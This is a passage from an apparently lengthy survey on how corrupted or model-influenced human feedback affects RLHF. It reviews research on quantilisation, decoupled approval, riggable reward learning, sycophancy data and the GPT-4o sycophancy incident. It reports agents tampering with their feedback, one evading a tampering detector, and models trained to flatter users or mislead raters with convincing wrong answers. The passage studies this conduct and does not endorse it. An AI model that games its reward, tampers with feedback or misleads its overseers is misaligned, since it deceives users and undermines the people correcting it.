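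After visiting every state, the agent ends up preferring one of them. Another possible world produces the same observations, but there the preferred state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest. Two corrupt states are enough to construct such a world. The agent's prior may make it unlikely, but no observation can rule it out.

An agent can protect itself against corrupted feedback through *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the options that look good enough, rather than taking the one that looks best. In the easy setting, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

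Suppose that 1% of the states are corrupt and δ is 0.9. Because high rewards are plentiful, at least 10% of the states make the list. At most a tenth of the listed states are corrupt, and at worst their true reward is zero. The agent therefore earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per step on average, so its regret per step is at most 0.19. With the best choice of δ, the general bound is

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(share of states that are corrupt))²

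When 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound falls to 0.06. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for tasks in which the agent can't stay in one state, but its guarantee is often much weaker.

On their grid, quantilisation helped most when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one. With four good tiles, each worth 0.9, the quantilising agent earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on δ, while Q-learning earned 0.01. With one good tile, the quantilising agent earned 0.05 to 0.38.

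This method's guarantee is weak for flattery because flattering answers are common. In the running example, 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user's false belief. If we treat each answer as a state, weight it by its base probability and count the agreeing ones as corrupt, the bound on regret is 0.80, so a policy that picks at random among the well-rated answers is guaranteed only a fifth of the maximum reward.

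### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The robot has trouble because it learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile.

With decoupled feedback, an agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right.

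This works because a faulty sensor corrupts every observation the agent makes in one place, whatever the observation is about. Everitt and colleagues say that mistakes by a human evaluator probably need different assumptions. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, asking more raters about the same flattering answer only repeats the error.

### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method. In its model, a *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*, the agent asks the user about an action at each step and receives a possibly corrupted score. The score represents how much the user approves of the action, taking its long-term consequences into account.

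In ordinary training, the agent requests feedback on the action it is taking. In *decoupled approval*, it draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and requests feedback on the other. Training then uses that feedback to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Their guarantee requires corruption to add an amount, c, to the reply that may depend on the action the agent took but not on the query. Suppose the user gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 points to any score recorded in that step. Under ordinary training, honest work receives a score of 1 and tampering receives 10. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the added points average 5 for either query. The average scores are then 6 for honest work and 5 for tampering, so honest work still scores one point higher.

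The general proof takes only a few lines. The method is a form of *policy gradient* training, which changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes the queried action k more probable. On average, the change is proportional to

average of [(approval of k + c) × ∇log π(k)]

The action taken determines c and is independent of k, so this equals

average of [approval of k × ∇log π(k)] + (average of c) × (average of ∇log π(k))

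The last factor is always zero. Averaging ∇log π(k) over the policy's own choices means summing π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k), which is the sum of ∇π(k). Since the probabilities add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0. The offset therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as with uncorrupted approval.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

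| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, blocks not used for feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time tampers when it happens to pass the blocks, but does not seek them out. The tampering detector was accurate on agents trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

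Uesato and colleagues took the approval scores from a network they had trained on the true rewards, so no human judgment was involved. They also concede that assuming an offset independent of the query is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for actions they call *self-aggrandizing*, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves.

### From a faulty sensor to a persuasive answer

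Some of the ways a language model affects its raters do fit the assumption. A cheerful conversation might make a user more lenient, so that they add two points to any answer they score afterwards. Decoupling would remove this offset from single ratings, such as a thumbs-up. Comparisons already remove it, because both answers gain the same two points.

A persuasive answer doesn't fit, because the answer being judged is what causes the error. The offset now depends on the query, so it becomes c(k), and the proof breaks at the step that separates c from ∇log π(k). The extra term is

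sum over k of π(k) × c(k) × ∇log π(k) = ∇(average of c)

The average offset grows fastest in this direction. Training therefore raises approval and persuasion together, and weights a point of each equally. In the running example, the correction should lead by 1.386, but raters who switch 40% of their choices give the agreeing answer an offset of 1.466. Because the offset is larger, training increases agreement. Drawing the rated answer independently of the answer shown to the user makes no difference, because the rater still has to read the rated answer.

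Uesato and colleagues explain their method by comparing it with an impractical ideal, in which a supervisor reads a description of every action before the agent takes it. If the action is pushing a block, reading the description doesn't impair the supervisor's judgment. If the action is giving an answer, the supervisor has to read either the answer itself, which could impair that judgment, or a summary that omits the details needed to judge it.

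They suspect that a weaker guarantee could hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. That guarantee would not cover the running example, where agreeing answers are common from the start.

### Influence without wrong labels

A model can affect its own training even when every label is right. In RLHF, raters usually compare the model's own answers, so the model's tendencies determine which qualities appear together in those answers.

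Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. They then trained it with RLHF on its own answers, using GPT-4.1 as the rater.

When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the comparisons in the dataset, only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people did the rating, these two figures were 36% and 1.3%.

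The reward model could not distinguish which of the two qualities had caused the preference. Given pairs with similar content, it scored the version containing "AI" higher 77% of the time. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of the language model's answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. In further tests, best-of-N amplified all nine other habits that Hahm and colleagues built into models in the same way, including promoting brands, making sexist claims and seeking self-preservation.

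None of these labels is corrupt, because a fully informed rater would also choose the better answer. Methods for detecting wrong labels would therefore find nothing to correct. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word to quality, so their experiment does not show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

### Steering what gets learned

The systems considered so far take the feedback process as given and maximise its output. A system that plans ahead while it is still learning its goal could also try to influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have in order to prevent this.

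A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the system's actions can only reveal those facts. It is *unriggable* if the system's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Being a banker is worth 10 points if that turns out to be the right career, and being a doctor is worth 1 point if that does. Whether the process can be rigged depends on what the child knows about the parents:

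| What the child knows in advance | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the first case, it makes no difference whom the child asks. In the last, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent, and a child that maximises points will ask the mother. It would do so even if it lost a point for asking her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her would then be one point worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a certain loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled, whereas an unriggable process never does.

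The middle case can still be harmful. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of learning to favour White, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

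A system may also avoid learning. In a small simulated world used by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent did not ask. While uncertain, it could count the banker's 10 points at half their value, so it pursued them directly and expected a reward of 4.9 points. Its true reward was −0.1, while an agent that accepted the parents' answer would have received 0.9.

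Armstrong and colleagues propose having the system learn from a counterfactual. A system told to maximise the reward function that someone will write down in an hour can write that function itself. It gains nothing by interfering if it is instead told to maximise the function the person would have written had the system never been switched on. True labels are counterfactual in the same way, because they are the labels an unswayed rater would have chosen, and it is difficult to find out what those are.

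Ordinary RLHF gives the policy no incentive to plan such interference, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and the policy earns no reward for changing the labels in a later dataset. A dataset collected before training is also uninfluenceable, although it can still be wrong, as when raters have a fixed bias. But Armstrong and colleagues expect any process people can modify while it runs to be almost certainly riggable. This would include a system that keeps learning from its users and plans over many conversations.

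### When influence changes what people want

The definition of a true label assumes there is a fact about what the unswayed rater would choose. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximise if people's judgments change, partly because of the system itself.

A *dynamic reward Markov decision process* represents both a person's cognitive state and the world around them. The cognitive state includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each possible cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

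They give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob's original reward function scores showing him these theories at −100, but once he believes them, he scores each further showing at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob ends up satisfied, though he would have objected before he was converted.

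The mathematics alone cannot determine which version of Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers describe a different situation. For example, they could describe a pupil who dreads music lessons but comes to love them.

They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
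| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little beyond inaction |
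| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on their model to argue that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

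Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem either. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, since the system would lose more from the first showing than it would gain. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it and one that plans further may not.

Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer changes a rater's mind, the rating reflects the new view, so even a system that plans only one step ahead can gain by persuading the rater.

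For a question of fact, we can reasonably define the true label as the one an informed and unswayed rater would choose. This definition adopts a privileged reward, but few people would object to privileging the version of the rater who knows the truth. Choosing which version of a user to privilege is harder if an answer changes their taste in poetry or their ambitions, because neither version has to be mistaken about anything.

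### A second round of labels

Unplanned influence also matters. If a trained policy is more persuasive than the base policy and developers collect new comparisons on its answers, the new labels will be worse than the old ones.

In the first round of the running example, raters who would have chosen the correction 80% of the time switched 40% of those choices, and training at β = 5 raised agreement from 30% to 39%. Suppose that the answers in the second round sway raters in 60% of these choices. (Whether sway really grows in this way is an empirical question.) The observed preference is then

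0.80 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.32

The score gap is log(0.68/0.32) = 0.754 in favour of agreeing. If the developer trains again from the same base policy, the odds of agreeing become

(3/7) × (0.68/0.32)⁵ = 0.429 × 43.3 = 18.6

so the new policy agrees with the false belief in 95% of false-belief prompts. If the developer trains from the first-round policy instead, it agrees in 97%.

The growth in sway accounts for nearly all of this. If raters were still swayed 40% of the time, a second round would give 39% again if it started from the same base policy, and 49% if it started from the first-round policy. A developer can measure the harm from a fixed bias once and expect to see it again, but agent-influenced corruption can make that first measurement badly out of date.

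Most theory does not cover such changes. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves guarantees for learning from varied groups of raters. It assumes the policy does not affect those groups, but acknowledges that this is rarely true once a model is in use.

### Where repeated rounds lead

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models such a loop over many rounds. In each round, users choose their favourite from K outputs, the next model trains on the chosen outputs, and users' preferences move part of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(τ × reward), where τ is the sharpness of users' choices, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same formula as for penalised training, with τ in place of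 β.

If the model trains only on chosen outputs, any output will end up with a probability of 1 if it starts out probable enough and users' preferences already lean toward it. Wei and colleagues call this *winner lock-in*.

The running example can behave similarly. Suppose raters get used to agreement, so that the share of choices swayed is always 10 percentage points higher than the share of agreeing answers from the last policy they saw. The developer retrains from the same base policy each time. If 30% of the answers in the first round agree, agreement rises to 39%, then 73%, then more than 99.9%. If the developer instead arranges for only 20% of the first answers raters see to agree, agreement falls to 11%, then 3%, then 0.7%. The tipping point between these outcomes is a starting share of about 26%.

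The theory of *performative prediction*, which studies models whose use changes the data they later learn from, gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a single result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains why RLHF generally fails one of them. The condition requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers, but reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large one in behaviour. In the example, moving the observed preference for the correction from 52% to 48% raises agreement from 22% to 39% at β = 5, and from 0.8% to 96% at β = 50.

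Even when training settles down, the result may be poor. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that earlier methods based on repeated retraining aim for a *stable* policy, one that is the best response to the conditions it has created. A different policy might earn more under the conditions that it would create. The paper seeks the policy that earns the most once its effects on those conditions are counted. For a system that learns from raters, however, that could be the policy that makes raters easiest to please, which is also the weakness of real-time reward.

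Wei and colleagues show that mixing in enough fixed reference data gives the loop a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. Their bound on how strongly retraining reacts to changes in the model is 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), or about 139 when τ is 1. With τ at 1, a proof that relies on this bound requires chosen outputs to make up less than 1/139 of the data, so more than 99% must be reference data, though far less may be enough in practice.

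In the running example, the reference data would be trusted labels on false-belief prompts. Trusted labels would have to make up 6.25% of these comparisons in the first round and 37.5% in the second to bring the pooled preference for the correction back up to 50%, the point at which training no longer increases agreement.

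## Do rating errors cancel out? The evidence from sycophancy

The guarantees for random flips do not apply if raters' errors consistently favour agreement with the user. Such a bias is hard to measure because an answer that agrees with the user may also be true, kind or easy to follow, and a fully informed rater could prefer it for any of those reasons.

Researchers therefore need to know whether the user was right and how else the two answers differed, as well as how often raters choose the answer that agrees with the user.

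### How much does matching the user's beliefs count?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the effect statistically. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

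All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

A shift from 50% to 56% adds 0.241 to a score gap. In the running example, this would cut the correction's lead from 1.386 to 1.145, and at β = 5 the trained policy would agree with the false belief in 0.14% of prompts rather than 0.04%. The same shift would do far more harm where unswayed raters are indifferent, raising agreement from 30% to 59%.

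This estimate is an average over all kinds of prompts, so the bias could be much stronger on a few of them. It also relies on GPT-4 to identify which answers were untruthful.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions, so they knew which answer was wrong. For each misconception they generated 4,096 answers that endorsed it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these endorsements above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

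Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each response endorsing a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers' judgments to be more reliable than those of a user who believed the misconception, because the crowdworkers hadn't stated it themselves.

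### The lean differs between datasets

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis of existing comparisons but separated true claims from false ones. An AI judge labelled the validity of each user's claim and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The judge matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples.

The figures below are the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

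| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, that preference was strongest for invalid moral claims, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. High stakes had no consistent effect either. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

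Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer flattery. They also point out that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general even if raters make no errors. If users are usually right, raters will correctly reward agreement most of the time.

Some of the lean may be about tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants compared comments with more receptive rewrites that reached the same conclusion. On a scale from −2 for the original to +2 for the rewrite, their average preference was about 1 when a person had written the original.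 If informed raters would make the same choice, a preference for tact is not corruption, and developers could satisfy it with answers that correct the user tactfully.

### What users reward

Experiments can control the answers that people see. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the poster in each case. Participants then read an AI reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

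Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live-chat experiment, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot about 59% of the time.

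Reading or talking to the sycophantic version also made participants judge themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They gave their quality ratings only after this shift.

The live-chat result is weaker evidence of error, because nobody established who was right in the participants' own conflicts. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the non-sycophantic chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some users may have rated it lower for condemning them unfairly. None of the experiments had a neutral version for comparison, which Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation.

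*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a chatbot: an ordinary one with no special instructions, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, and mildly and strongly sycophantic ones. On a factual benchmark with a user pushing back, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Users nevertheless found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary and sycophantic versions. Such ratings would penalise a move toward accuracy, but would not clearly reward or discourage further sycophancy.

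In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, well above the one-third expected by chance, but many participants (45.4%) chose another. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

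Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude are similarly mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with this risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Where the distortion seemed to have happened, approval stayed above the baseline for beliefs about reality but fell well below it for value judgments and actions. Users may notice some kinds of harm and mark them down, but a user who has accepted a false belief has no obvious reason to give a thumbs-down.

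### Biases that persist in reward models

Rating errors affect training only if the reward model learns them. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and only two preferred a user's wrong guess more than half the time. The oldest did so 63% of the time and a recent one 58%.

Some other biases differ in direction between reward models. The oldest reward model favoured long answers, whereas several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to developers' efforts to remove the original bias from the training data.

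Every model they tested preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a note of doubt. When the correct answer came with such a note, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Deleting a single direction from a model's activations had not worked for sycophancy, but it did reduce the biases about length and uncertainty, with little loss on a general benchmark.

These tests cannot show how much of the bias came from raters and how much from the way the reward models learned.

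### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, including the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

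The tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. By then, the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

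One deployment can show that this failure is possible at a large developer and that user approval is a poor test for it. An A/B test that measures approval has the same bias as the approval data used in training, and testing more users does not remove that bias.

To find out how much the thumbs data contributed, OpenAI would have had to train otherwise identical models with and without it and compare them on prompts that contain false beliefs. Even a clear difference could have arisen either because users rewarded agreement or because the thumbs data diluted an older signal that discouraged it. The users in the A/B tests may also have liked other improvements in the update.

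### How a rational user can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that people need not be vain or careless to prefer agreement. Its simulated user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

The user begins with even odds on a question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which independently points to the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds.

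Each claim multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a lead of 12 claims for the wrong side is enough to make the user 99% sure of a falsehood. If the user currently gives the falsehood a probability of q, the chance that the next claim supports it is

πq + 0.4(1 − π)

With an impartial chatbot, this is always 40%, and the user tends to drift toward the truth. At π = 0.5, it reaches 50% when q is 0.6, and when q is higher the user tends to drift further into error. A single misleading claim at the start moves the user from 50% to exactly 60%.

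Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, π. The share of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood was close to zero with an impartial chatbot, significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and about half at π = 1. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every level.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose what to mention. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, whereas a piece reported at random supports it 40% of the time. Users warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled much less often and could easily detect heavy sycophancy, but moderate sycophancy still misled significantly more of them than an impartial chatbot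 did. Warned users found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot used only true evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also treats sycophancy as a problem of how a chatbot samples what it tells the user.

Chandra and colleagues did not model ratings, but their result has implications for them. At π = 1, about half the users become sure of the truth and half become sure of the falsehood, so their errors about the vaccine do not shift the average belief. If each user then rates answers to their own prompts, both halves will prefer answers that agree with them. Only the mistaken half will make labelling errors as a result, and all of those errors will favour agreement.

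### When training reduces sycophancy

Training on ratings does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. With more answers to choose from, the selected ones were less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Yet during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they liked it.

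Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think that earlier stages of training also contributed to its sycophancy. However, a finished assistant is hard to compare with a raw text predictor, because the predictor's answers are often incoherent or unresponsive. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three training pipelines from start to finish. After it filtered out such answers, only 15–48% of the raw predictors' answers remained, compared with over 90% for most of the later versions.

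A model can also become more sycophantic when the labels show no preference for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user challenges it, and traced an increase to DPO on a dataset in which a search found no obvious examples of this behaviour. The chosen and rejected answers in the pairs that the search returned differed in quality for reasons unrelated to agreement.

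When an AI system does the rating, the direction of its errors depends partly on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

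### Which models get the direction right?

Random flips never reverse a majority, even when their rate varies from pair to pair. They therefore cannot explain why Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, unless informed voters would have favored them too. In Community Alignment, preferences on such claims are nearly even, so random errors remain a possible explanation. A bias toward agreement that almost cancels a true preference for correction would also produce nearly even preferences.

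The adversarial model allows errors in any direction, so no evidence about their direction can contradict it. For the same reason, it cannot help developers predict what their raters will favour. Its worst case is also too pessimistic for the many comparisons in which raters reject the sycophantic answer.

Raters favored agreement in Chatbot Arena and in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which fits a fixed preference for agreement. But the size of that preference, and sometimes its direction, depends on the raters and the kind of claim. Shapira and colleagues can allow for this variation because they define the bias statistic B separately for each prompt. A developer who measures B on one dataset still cannot assume that it will be the same on another.

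A rater's partial view of the facts explains why crowdworkers choose the correction less reliably when a misconception is hard. It doesn't explain the imagined disputes well, because participants read essentially the same story that had led the Reddit forum to conclude that the poster was in the wrong, but they also read a reply telling them that they were right.

That reply may have appealed to the raters' existing preference for agreement, or it may have changed their minds before they rated it. In a single round of ratings, both produce errors in the same direction.

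## Do raters err more as the model is trained? The evidence on persuasion

Raters' error rate should rise as the model is trained if training teaches the model to persuade them, but it should stay the same if raters merely have a fixed preference for agreement.

The usual measure is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. To compare it before and after training, researchers need tasks with known answers and raters who do not know which version of the model wrote each answer.

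### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for reading comprehension and programming. Its models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now old.

In the reading task, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Panels of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem.

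For reading, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two alternative reward models. One was task-specific and learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

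Human raters then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
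|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were rarely more correct after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so it does not reflect changes in which questions the model could answer. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time. The methods for random flips cannot handle such labels because they require a flip rate below one half.

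Carelessness does not explain the increase. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible raters do not explain it either, since 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups made more errors with the trained model. The programming result is the least certain, as it had ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

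Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant, invented evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more plausible. The model's programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let raters find the mistake.

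For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had raters judge the results on 160 of the questions. The outputs became more correct, and the false-positive rate rose much less. For reading, this was partly because that reward did not encourage good explanations, so the arguments were unconvincing and left raters unsure. For programming, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. Training therefore makes errors this convincing only if wrong outputs can earn the reward.

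### Rising errors from unchanging raters

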